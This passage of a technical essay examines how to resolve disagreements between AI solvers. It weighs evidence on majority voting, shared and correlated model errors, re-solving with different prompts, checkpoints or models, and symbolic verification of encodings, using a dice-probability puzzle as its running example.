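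More samples from the same model don't change its accuracy or concentration, so they can't turn a negative margin positive. Adding a different solver can, even if it is no more accurate. Suppose the model with a concentration of 0.9 is combined with an equal number of votes from a second model that has the same accuracy and concentration but a different most common wrong answer. No wrong answer can then get more than 30% of the combined votes, while the right answer still gets 40%.

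Shen and Yao measured concentration by sampling models 20 times per question. They looked only at questions where the most frequent answer was wrong, drawn from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. On many of these questions, every wrong sample gave the same answer. Concentration was higher in larger models and in those designed for reasoning. Part of the concentration is due to selection, because the study included only questions where a wrong answer had won the vote. The results therefore describe cases where voting fails and don't measure concentration on an average question.

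### A model that agrees with itself

Many systems treat self-consistency as a measure of confidence, accepting an answer if, say, 45 of 50 samples agree on it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this practice with 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They put questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano, 50 times each, producing 265,000 samples.

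Ding tested whether the most frequent answer to a question is more likely to be right when a larger share of samples give it. The rank correlation between that share and correctness is 0 if there is no such tendency, and higher the stronger the tendency is. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. Agreement was somewhat informative in every case, but much less than a confidence score should be.

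The lowest correlation came from GPT-4.1 on GPQA, even though this model agreed with itself the most:

| Model on GPQA | Results with at least 80% agreement | Most frequent answer right, all results | Most frequent answer right, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in steps | 59% | 58% | 72% |
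| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval: 40% to 56%). Keeping only these answers raised accuracy from 48% to 52%. For the mini model on the same questions, the same filter raised accuracy from 52% to 64%.

Bad luck in sampling doesn't fully explain these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 found it confidently wrong, with at least 80% agreement and at most 30% of samples correct. The truth margin on such questions is strongly negative, so taking 500 samples instead of 50 would only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

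Some of the agreement came from where an answer was listed rather than what it said. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and sampled the models again. GPT-4.1's most frequent answer had the same content in every order on 56% of the questions, while the mini model's did on only 35%. Both models chose option D less often than they should have, whatever it contained.

The audit is limited because the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and because nobody recorded the exact version of each model. Ding later repeated part of the test on 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did (89% against 82% on average), while both were right on 48% of questions. Some official answers may also be wrong, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

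The larger question is whether the result applies to newer models, since GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and wasn't trained to reason at length before answering, and most of the prompts didn't ask for reasoning. Ding also ran a small check on three more recent Claude models, with 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Opus 4.7 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. The problem therefore extends to another developer's models and to models that reason, but these rates are rough because there were so few questions. Opus 4.7's answers agreed with each other the most, yet it was less accurate than Sonnet 4.6, much like GPT-4.1 and its mini version.

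Even so, agreement was a good guide to when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the GPT-4.1 family's answers, stopping once a consensus had formed cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

### Errors that different models share

A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes differ, using hundreds of models' answers from two public leaderboards.

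| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong options were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

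These percentages correspond to the 80% in the worked example. Replacing 80% with 60% raises the chance that two independent solvers who agree are right from 87% to 90%, and replacing it with 42% raises it to 93%. So the example is somewhat pessimistic for an average pair of models from that period. But more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that shared mistakes are the last to disappear.

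Some of this overlap has causes other than the models thinking alike. Question writers include wrong options meant to be tempting, so even unrelated solvers would agree more often than the table's last column implies. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer also count as sharing an error.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the Claude models and tried to allow for each model's preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those 14, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected from their preferences alone. GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, also clearly more than expected. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

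How often two models choose the same wrong answer is only part of the problem. The other part is how often both are wrong in the first place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a November 2026 paper, studied this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether given claims were true. They split the rate of shared errors into two parts. For two models with the same error rate p, the formula is:

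chance that both fail = p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. In the worked example p is 0.3, so the formula becomes 0.09 + correlation × 0.21. The correlation is about 0.19 for the solvers that struggle with the same hard questions, about −0.19 for those with opposite strengths, and 1 for a solver and its copy.

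Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

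The formula shows how this can happen. For two solvers that each fail 30% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failure from 16.6% to 14.5%. But if the less correlated solver fails 35% of the time, joint failure goes back up to 16.2%. A weak solver chosen only because it is different may therefore add very little.

Shared error also limits how much averaging helps. In another November 2026 paper, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.51 million answers. For a typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors was common to all its samples on a question. If a model overestimated a quantity by a factor of a hundred once, it usually did so every time.

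A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent answers:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.906, 30 samples from one model are worth 30 / 27.3, or about 1.1, independent ones. In practice, combining 30 samples reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, whereas it would have fallen by at least 74% if the samples had also been unbiased on each question. Answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from 30 different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. These models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and larger ones might share either less error or more.

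For any single question, the samples behaved as if they were independent, but they all scattered around the same wrong value. Similarly, the solvers in the worked example fail independently within the hard half but still fail together overall. Three rounds of discussion between the models reduced the spread of their answers by 93%, which would have made the answers look far more reliable, but the shared error barely changed.

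All these measurements required an answer key, which is usually missing in a real dispute. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. They ask each model separately about two contradictory claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and we know this without checking the arithmetic. The number of such cases is a minimum for how often the models fail together. The check can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are also consistent.

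## Does a different prompt, checkpoint or model give a different chance of error?

Averaging more samples from the same solver reduces random scatter. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), the scatter in answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to graduate-level science questions shrank in proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the samples share, so a useful re-solve has to change something about the solver.

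A new prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters. An earlier checkpoint has different parameters but comes from the same training run and has learned from much of the same data. A different model usually has different parameters, architecture and training methods, although its developer probably used a lot of the same public text. In most experiments, a new model avoids old mistakes most often and a new prompt least often, as we might expect from these differences. Some of the results are hard to compare, though, because a different solver can also be a worse one.

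### Changing the prompt

A new prompt can reword the question, prescribe another method or supply different examples. For the dice puzzle, a reworded prompt might replace "at least one shows a six" with "the dice are not both below six", while a prompt that prescribes a method might tell the solver to write out all 36 rolls. A solver could easily repeat the reasoning that led Solution A to a count of 12 if the question is only reworded, but is less likely to do so if it has to list every roll.

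There is little evidence that rewording the prompt helps much. Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, yet many of GPT-4.1's confident errors appeared under every prompt. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) estimates that the choice of model accounts for about 7% of the variation in models' errors on an education task, and the choice of prompt for about 2%. However, the 95% interval for the prompt runs from 0% to 58%, so its effect could still be large.

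Prescribing different methods looks more promising. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used 12 prompts that each directed a model to a different aspect of a proof's correctness. Combining the 12 verdicts worked better than running the best single prompt 12 times, even though the researchers chose the repeated prompt's voting threshold after seeing which one worked best. Merging all 12 prompts into one long prompt worked about as well as a basic prompt, so the benefit seems to come from looking for different things in separate runs. These models were reviewing proofs, though, and the same may not hold when a model solves a problem from scratch.

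Examples in the prompt mattered more in the early 2020s, before models reasoned in steps unprompted. Researchers then built prompt ensembles, which asked one model the same question with several sets of examples or instructions and combined the answers. Those results are now mostly of historical interest. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) left examples out of a large experiment because earlier work had found that they made almost no difference to whether code was correct or how it was structured.

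### Prompts, languages and models on the same problems

That experiment is the fullest comparison of these changes. It used 224 contest-style programming problems, excluding those that most models found very easy or very hard. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote programs in five languages under three prompts. One prompt gave only the task, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. The models wrote five programs for each combination, about 200,000 in total. The researchers discarded the 40.8% that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had admitted only programs that passed a screening.

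To see whether two programs fail together more than they should, Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of tests that both fail with the number expected if their failures were independent:

expected shared failures = (failures of program A × failures of program B) / number of tests

Suppose there are ten tests, and one program fails four of them while another fails five. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to share 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. If they actually share four, the excess is 2, or about 2.4 standard deviations.

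The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. These scores partly reflect the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, since the formula treats all tests as equally difficult. But a shared failure does the same damage to a vote whatever its cause.

Changing the prompt hardly affected the score, which stayed between 1.98 and 2.08 for every pair of prompts. The choice of models mattered much more. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, and a pair of weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40.

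The researchers then simulated majority votes among three or five programs. They measured what they call redundancy effectiveness, the share of the possible benefit that voting actually delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

For example, suppose the programs in a group are fully correct on 80% of problems on average, and voting would raise this to 95% if their failures were independent. If voting raises it only to 86%, the effectiveness is 6 / 15 = 0.40.

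| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two prompts, languages or models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The last row covers three comparisons that happened to give the same figure. Using several prompts instead of one raised the effectiveness of a three-program vote from 0.41 to 0.44, and using several models instead of one raised it from 0.27 to 0.44. All twelve models did better when grouped with programs from other models than with more of their own.

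The same-model row is especially relevant to a re-solve. Each model wrote programs in five languages and under three prompts, so a random group of three programs from one model will almost always contain different prompts or languages. Even with that variety, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Re-solving with the same model and a different prompt would probably not do much better. A prompt that specified a particular algorithm might have worked better than a general request for something unconventional, but the experiment didn't include one.

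The faulty programs show why superficial variety helps so little. The researchers read about 650 of them, from 15 problems. On one problem about connections in a grid, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and did not account for how its values were arranged. Eleven of the 34 came from a single model.

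The practical gain from voting was also small. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a vote among five. The strongest pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. One pair of weak models was less reliable in five-program votes than its individual programs were on average.

None of these models was among the strongest when the study appeared. Ron and colleagues repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and also found that programs from different sources often had the same mistakes. Among programs that failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%). For pairs written in different programming languages, it was 81 of 146, also about 55%.

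In their results, one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173 instead of 387. Much of the improvement from voting therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one solver makes, but in a real dispute it is hard to know whether the mistake is of that kind.

### Changing the checkpoint

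Li and colleagues studied problems that a model solves during training but later fails. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 mathematics problems, using two training methods, and saved eight checkpoints in each main reinforcement-learning run. Each checkpoint answered each question once at temperature 0. Between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions that the final model got wrong had been solved by at least one earlier checkpoint, depending on the model, method and benchmark.

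The paper's abstract calls this range a share of the final model's errors, but the formula and results table give it as a share of all questions. At the low end, the final model solved 79.8% of a set of mathematics problems, while 86.2% were solved by at least one checkpoint. That 6.4-point gap is 6.4% of all questions but about 32% of the final model's errors.

The high end of the range comes from GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. The final model got 25.3% right, about what guessing would produce, and at least one checkpoint was right on 81.4%. Eight solvers guessing at random would do even better. The chance that all eight miss a question is 0.75⁸, or 10%, so at least one would be right on 90% of questions. This result is no evidence that the model lost the ability to answer these questions during training.

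Luck also matters on open questions. If each of eight checkpoints has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one will succeed 57% of the time. Voting would rarely benefit from this, because it can't identify the one right answer among seven others.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested voting, taking the most frequent answer from 64 samples per problem from a reinforcement-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was about 13% when all 64 samples came from the final checkpoint, and above 21% when eight came from each of eight checkpoints. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this is a gain of between two and three problems. But using several checkpoints also raised voting accuracy by more than seven percentage points on the 2025 AIME and on an easier competition, so the gain is less likely to be luck.

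Forgotten solutions can't explain all of the vote's improvement. On the 2024 AIME, spreading the samples over checkpoints raised the chance of at least one right answer by more than 19 points, and the vote's accuracy rose by less than half as much. On the 2025 problems, that chance rose by only about four points, but the vote's accuracy rose by about seven. At least some of that improvement must have come from problems the final checkpoint already sometimes got right. Mixing checkpoints may have scattered votes that would otherwise have gone to one popular wrong answer.

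Reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of a single sample but makes the samples more alike, as *Adapter Thickets* (2026) explains. The paper split a fixed training budget among several adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to one model. Voting worked better with these adapters than with a single adapter that received the whole budget. A final checkpoint may likewise solve problems well on its own but be of little use for second opinions.

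*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also found useful differences within a training run. Combining ten late checkpoints of a hierarchical reasoning model improved its accuracy by 9.2%. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) tested a series of coding models made by blending and extrapolating the parameters of trained models. On a set of hard programming problems, 24.4% were solved by every model in the series, 28.5% by none, and 47.2% by only some.

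Again, one can recover less than that 47.2% suggests. On another version of the benchmark, spreading 250 attempts over a chosen pool of these models raised the chance of at least one correct program by only 3.3% over the best single model. Programmers can run tests to find the correct attempt, but most disputes about reasoning have no such test, so the gain there could be even smaller.

The more basic obstacle is that people who use a commercial model can usually access only finished versions, while its developers can save as many checkpoints as they like. People who train their own models can save only adapters, which take up much less space. When Li and colleagues tried this, voting over samples from eight saved adapters still gave better results than voting over samples from the last one.

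Anyone can make a related comparison with open-weight models by asking a fine-tuned model and its base model the same questions. Li and colleagues did this for 13 public models. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of questions that the base model got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong ranged from 6.1% to 16.0%. For example, training raised OpenR1-7B's score on olympiad problems from 42.5% to 56.6%. Since 9.2% of the problems went from right to wrong, 23.3% must have gone from wrong to right. If the two versions disagree on one of these problems and exactly one is right, it is the base model only 9.2 / 32.5, or 28%, of the time. Disagreement from an older version can be a reason to recheck an answer, but it would be a mistake to let the older version overrule the newer one.

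### Changing the model

Shen and Yao report the most striking result in favor of different models. To test whether the outside models in their blind panel mattered, they replaced all three with fresh samples of Qwen3-8B, which solved the same disputed questions.

| Benchmark | Disputed questions | Mixed panel right | Three samples of Qwen3-8B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (story puzzles) | 43 | 55.8% | 51.2% |
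| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linking facts) | 26 | 53.9% | 19.2% |
| MuSiQue (linking facts) | 106 | 54.7% | 24.5% |

The fall from 53.9% to 19.2% rests on small counts, 14 right answers against 5. MuSiQue gives better evidence because its counts are larger, 58 against 26. On the story puzzles, the panels' scores differed by only two questions.

However, the outside models may have done better because their errors were different or because they made fewer errors. They were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters to Qwen3-8B's 8 billion. On both fact-linking benchmarks, the mixed panel was right on every question that the Qwen3-8B panel got right. If the outside models had made different errors but just as many, we would expect the Qwen3-8B panel to get a few questions right that the mixed panel got wrong. This suggests that the outside models did better largely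 because they made fewer errors.

It may not be the whole explanation. When Shen and Yao used an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model as the base, the same outside panel still raised accuracy from 66.0% to 68.5% on MuSR and from 76.9% to 78.0% on MMLU-Pro. Those gains amount to only five and four questions, so they are weak evidence. With two more outside models, for five solvers in total, the panel did equally well on two benchmarks and got one more question wrong on a third.

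Parulekar and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because their four models were all fairly small and every panel had twelve votes. The mixed panel took three solutions from each model, and each single-model panel took all twelve from one. Over all questions, majority voting scored 68.9% with the mixed panel, 68.3% with either Gemma or Phi-4 alone, 64.9% with Qwen3-8B and 57.6% with OLMo. The mixed panel was about four points better than the average single-model panel and less than one point better than the best.

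The separate benchmarks give a different picture:

| Benchmark | Mixed panel | Best single-model panel |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 85.7% | 87.5% (Gemma) |
| Graduate-level science | 58.1% | 60.1% (Gemma) |
| Medicine | 66.3% | 70.5% (Phi-4) |
| Murder mysteries | 66.0% | 68.8% (Phi-4) |
| Object puzzles | 53.1% | 56.2% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Team allocation | 66.8% | 71.6% (Gemma) |
| Formal logic | 85.2% | 86.7% (Gemma) |

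On every benchmark, at least one single model beat the mixture. Part of that lead comes from picking the winner after seeing the scores, since the best of four noisy scores tends to overstate how good that model is. But the best model also varied by subject, and a mixed panel works well overall because it avoids depending on the wrong one. This makes it useful to people who don't know which model suits their question, though someone who does know might do better to use that model alone.

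The models did reason differently. Correct solutions from different models shared 28.5% of their steps, compared with 36.9% for correct solutions from the same model. The mixed panel produced at least one right solution on 93.6% of questions, compared with 83.4% to 87.0% for the single-model panels. Yet the mixed panel's vote was right on only 68.9%. As with checkpoints, most of the extra right answers were outvoted.

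*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even wider gap with 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

To isolate the effect of diversity, we need to compare groups of equally strong models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the majority votes of 200 especially diverse groups with those of less diverse groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. On MMLU-Pro, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 9.9 for the less diverse groups, and most of the other differences were also around one per hundred.

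The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. There, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 1.2 fewer right answers, because they left 5.5 more questions unanswered. That may be useful to someone who would rather leave a dispute open than settle it wrongly. Overall, diversity has a small effect once ability is held constant, much smaller than the 30-point differences in Shen and Yao's experiment.

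### When checkpoints beat other models

One result seems to contradict the idea that a different model is the best choice. Li and colleagues compared votes from three checkpoints of their Qwen model with votes from a mixture of three models: the final Qwen checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. With 64 samples per problem for both, the checkpoints scored more than four points higher on the 2024 AIME and more than nine points higher on the other two competitions.

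The likely reason is that the added models were weak. Both date from 2024, while the researchers had just trained the Qwen model on mathematics problems. They give no separate scores for the two added models, so we can't confirm this. Each of the three models supplied an equal share of the samples, so about two-thirds of the votes came from models that were probably worse at the task.

Adding samples from weaker models can make a vote favor the wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of samples and its most popular wrong answer in 30%, so the right answer usually wins. Two other models each give the right answer only 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. If we pool equal numbers of samples from all three, the right answer's share of the votes falls to (40 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 17%, while the wrong answer's share stays at 30%. If the two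 added models instead gave the right answer 70% of the time, its share would rise to 60%.

Differences in model strength could therefore explain why the two experiments had opposite results. Shen and Yao added models that were mostly much larger than their base model, and the mixed panel won easily. Li and colleagues probably added weaker ones, and the mixture lost. When Parulekar and colleagues mixed models of more similar ability, the result was close to that of the best single model. None of this shows that checkpoints make fewer shared errors than separate models do, because the checkpoints may just have been the stronger voters in Li and colleagues' comparison.

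*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models fail independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. When their errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model can be a better addition if it fails on different questions. In the dice dispute, a good second solver would be a model from another developer that is at least roughly as good at probability as the first. If only the first model is available, telling it to list all 36 rolls on a second attempt is probably better than rephrasing the question.

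## What does a symbolic route add, and where can it go wrong?

A model that re-solves the dice puzzle in prose may miscount the outcomes again, but a computer that runs through all 36 rolls won't. A symbolic route therefore removes most calculation errors. However, the computer receives only the encoding, which is the solver's translation of the problem into a formal language. If the solver misread the question, the computer will give an exact answer to the misread version.

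### Encoding the dice puzzle

The simplest encoding is a short program:

1. List all 36 pairs of numbers from 1 to 6.
2. Keep the pairs in which the first number or the second number is 6. Eleven remain.
3. Count the remaining pairs in which both numbers are 6. There is one.
4. Divide the second count by the first, which gives 1/11.

Suppose the solver instead writes step 2 as "keep the pairs in which the first number is 6". Six pairs remain, one of them is a double six, and the program prints 1/6. The program calculates correctly from a wrong encoding of the problem, so it produces no error message and gives the same result every time.

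There are at least three other ways to encode the puzzle:

| Encoding | What the solver writes | What the machine guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Code that lists and counts the rolls | The output follows from these instructions |
| Equations | p × 11/36 = 1/36 | p = 1/11 is the exact solution |
| Logical constraints | a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 6, and a = 6 or b = 6 | Exactly 11 pairs satisfy the constraints |
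| Formal theorem | "Of the 36 pairs, 11 contain a six, and one of those is a double six", with a proof | The theorem follows from the definitions |

The same misreading can occur in all four. In the equation, 6/36 would replace 11/36, giving p = 1/6. The theorem would state that six pairs begin with a six and that one of those is a double six, which is true but answers a different question.

Whoever writes the encoding should not have seen Solution A, or A's interpretation could easily end up in the code.

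### Writing the whole solution as a program

Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025), in *SymCode*, had models write each solution as a single Python program using SymPy, a library for exact algebra that keeps √2 as √2 instead of rounding it. The prompt also asked for assertions, which stop the program if a condition, such as a length being positive, is false. In a second version, if a program stopped with an error, the model got it back with the error message, usually for two or three attempts.

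The researchers compared this with three ways of prompting for prose, using 500 school-competition problems (MATH-500), 674 olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) and 60 AIME problems.

| Model | Test | Best prose method | Program | Program with debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | MATH-500 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| | OlympiadBench | 68.0% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| | AIME | 51.7% | 61.7% | 65.0% |
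| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 88.4% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| | OlympiadBench | 24.8% | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| | AIME | 11.6% | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | MATH-500 | 64.4% | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| | OlympiadBench | 36.8% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| | AIME | 23.3% | 25.0% | 31.7% |

Programs helped most on the harder tests. On the AIME, GPT-5-nano solved 39 problems with programs, up from 31 without them. Llama, the weakest of the three models at programming, matched its prose results on the olympiad problems only with debugging.

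GPT-OSS-20B's prose scores look suspiciously low. In *Contextual Drag*, the same model solved about half of a set of medium-difficulty AIME problems in prose. Something else in the setup, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered its scores here, which would exaggerate the benefit of programs.

Exact algebra accounted for much of the gain. The researchers removed parts of the method one after another and tested GPT-5-nano on the AIME each time. Its score fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without debugging, to 58.5% without assertions as well, and to 48.3% when ordinary numerical code also replaced SymPy. The programs then did slightly worse than prose reasoning.

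The researchers also sorted GPT-5-nano's AIME errors by hand. In prose, 41.4% were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were faulty logic. In the programs, 56.2% came from misinterpreting the problem and 31.3% from using SymPy's commands incorrectly. As in the dice example, the errors shifted from calculation to encoding. The share of misreadings would rise anyway once the arithmetic mistakes disappeared, so these figures don't show that programs cause more misreadings. The percentages for programs are also rough, since they are consistent with a sample of only 16 errors.

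Assertions offer little protection against a misreading. A model that mistakenly encodes "the first die is a six" might assert that the answer lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong answer, 1/6, would pass.

### Checking single claims

A solver can also reason in prose and have a machine check its equations. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (November 2026), Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer built a system that checks equations as the model writes them. It picks out each completed equation, skips those that look like definitions, and uses SymPy to compare the two sides numerically, trying several values for any variables.

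Each check has one of four outcomes:

- **Holds:** the two sides agree at the values tried. This is strong evidence that the equation is right, but not a proof.
- **Fails:** the two sides differ.
- **Not evaluable:** SymPy can't compute one of the sides.
- **Timeout:** the check takes too long.

The system interrupts the model only after a failure. It deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a short note, for example that the left side is −0.193 and the right side is 0.140. The model then continues from there. It gets at most three corrections per problem, and the notes never contain the right answer.

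Elimelech and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts per problem:

| Model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Each check took only about 25 milliseconds, and the models wrote only 6–7% more text. All of the improvement came from answers in which the checker found a failure, as we would expect if the corrections caused it.

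Many failures were harmless, though. For Qwen3-30B, the checker flagged over half of all answers, while only 38% of the model's unchecked answers were wrong. Even for the model where detection worked best, the checker found a failure in only 72% of wrong answers. So around half of Qwen3-30B's flagged answers, or more, would have been right anyway. Some of these flags probably caught slips that the model would have corrected itself. Others may have been false alarms, since the checker ignores the problem's assumptions. For example, √(x²) = x is correct if x is a positive length, but it fails if the checker tries a negative number.

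The opposite error matters more for settling disputes. Solution A may have reached 12 by adding the six rolls in which the first die is a six to the six in which the second is. The equation 6 + 6 = 12 is correct, but the sum counts the double six twice, and checking the equation alone cannot reveal this.

Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, studied steps of this kind in science problems. A solver might put the initial velocity into a formula that needs the final velocity. The arithmetic and units are right, so a symbolic checker accepts the step. The researchers generated 140,000 such steps by swapping formulas or variables in correct solutions and recalculating the results, then used the steps to train a model that judges whether a step fits the problem. The symbolic checker handled everything else. This division of labor seems sensible, but a fallible model again decides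 whether the encoding is right. Even when copying the given quantities and their units out of a question, a model made mistakes about 5% of the time, though it was a small one.

### Comparing two encodings

A single encoding may be wrong, so one remedy is to write two and compare them. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find faulty steps in models' reasoning. A model translates the problem and the reasoning trace into Prolog, a programming language for logic. It also restates each step more strictly, making any hidden assumptions explicit, and translates that version separately. If the two programs give incompatible versions of the same step, the system attributes the mismatch to the translation instead of the reasoning.

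Once a step passes this comparison, the system tests whether it follows from the earlier ones. It looks for a case in which the earlier steps are true and the new one is false. If there is none, the step follows. In the dice example, suppose a trace goes from "at least one die is a six" to "the first die is a six". If the first die shows 3 and the second shows 6, the earlier statement is true and the new one is false, so the step is invalid.

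Cui and colleagues tested this on 240 hand-checked traces, 30 from each of eight datasets. SymDiag's F1 score for telling sound traces from unsound ones was 70.7, higher than the scores of a model acting as judge, a reward model and a system based on another proof checker. F1 fell substantially when they removed the comparison of encodings. SymDiag was reviewing existing traces, so the test doesn't show how well two encodings would work in a blind re-solve.

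Over three rounds of feedback, what the paper calls translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost zero, and the share of cases that passed every check rose from 53.4% to 81.4%. The translation errors were syntax errors in the Prolog code, so their decline isn't direct evidence about encoding errors. Subtracting these and the programs that failed to run leaves failures of logic, which fell only from about 21% to about 18%. The feedback was very good at repairing broken code, but the figures don't show whether it repaired code that ran well and misrepresented the problem.

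The same model wrote both encodings. If it encodes "at least one six" as "the first die is a six" both times, the programs agree and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt barely changed which mistakes a model made, so comparing against an encoding from a different model would probably be a better test.

Encodings can also be made easier for a person to inspect. In *AMTFV* (2026), Zou, Zhu and colleagues separate the statement of what to compute from the code that computes it. One of their examples concerns a chocolate bar that costs c and a vanilla bar that costs c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, Kevin buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The model writes a three-line request:

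- **Context:** c is a symbol.
- **Object:** c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6).
- **Return:** the simplified expression.

A second component turns the request into code, and SymPy returns c for a difference that should have been zero, so the proposed total is wrong. A reader can compare the object line with the story without understanding any code. For the dice, the reader would easily spot a line that reads "the first die is a six".

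### A symbolic checker on physics problems

A machine can check only part of the work on some problems. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, tested a SymPy verifier on graduate and research-level problems from the TPBench benchmark. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and the researchers removed those with equivalent answers. The same model then checked each remaining solution step by step, writing SymPy scripts for the calculations. It repeated this ten times per solution, and the solution with the best average score was selected. If several tied, the model compared them in pairs.

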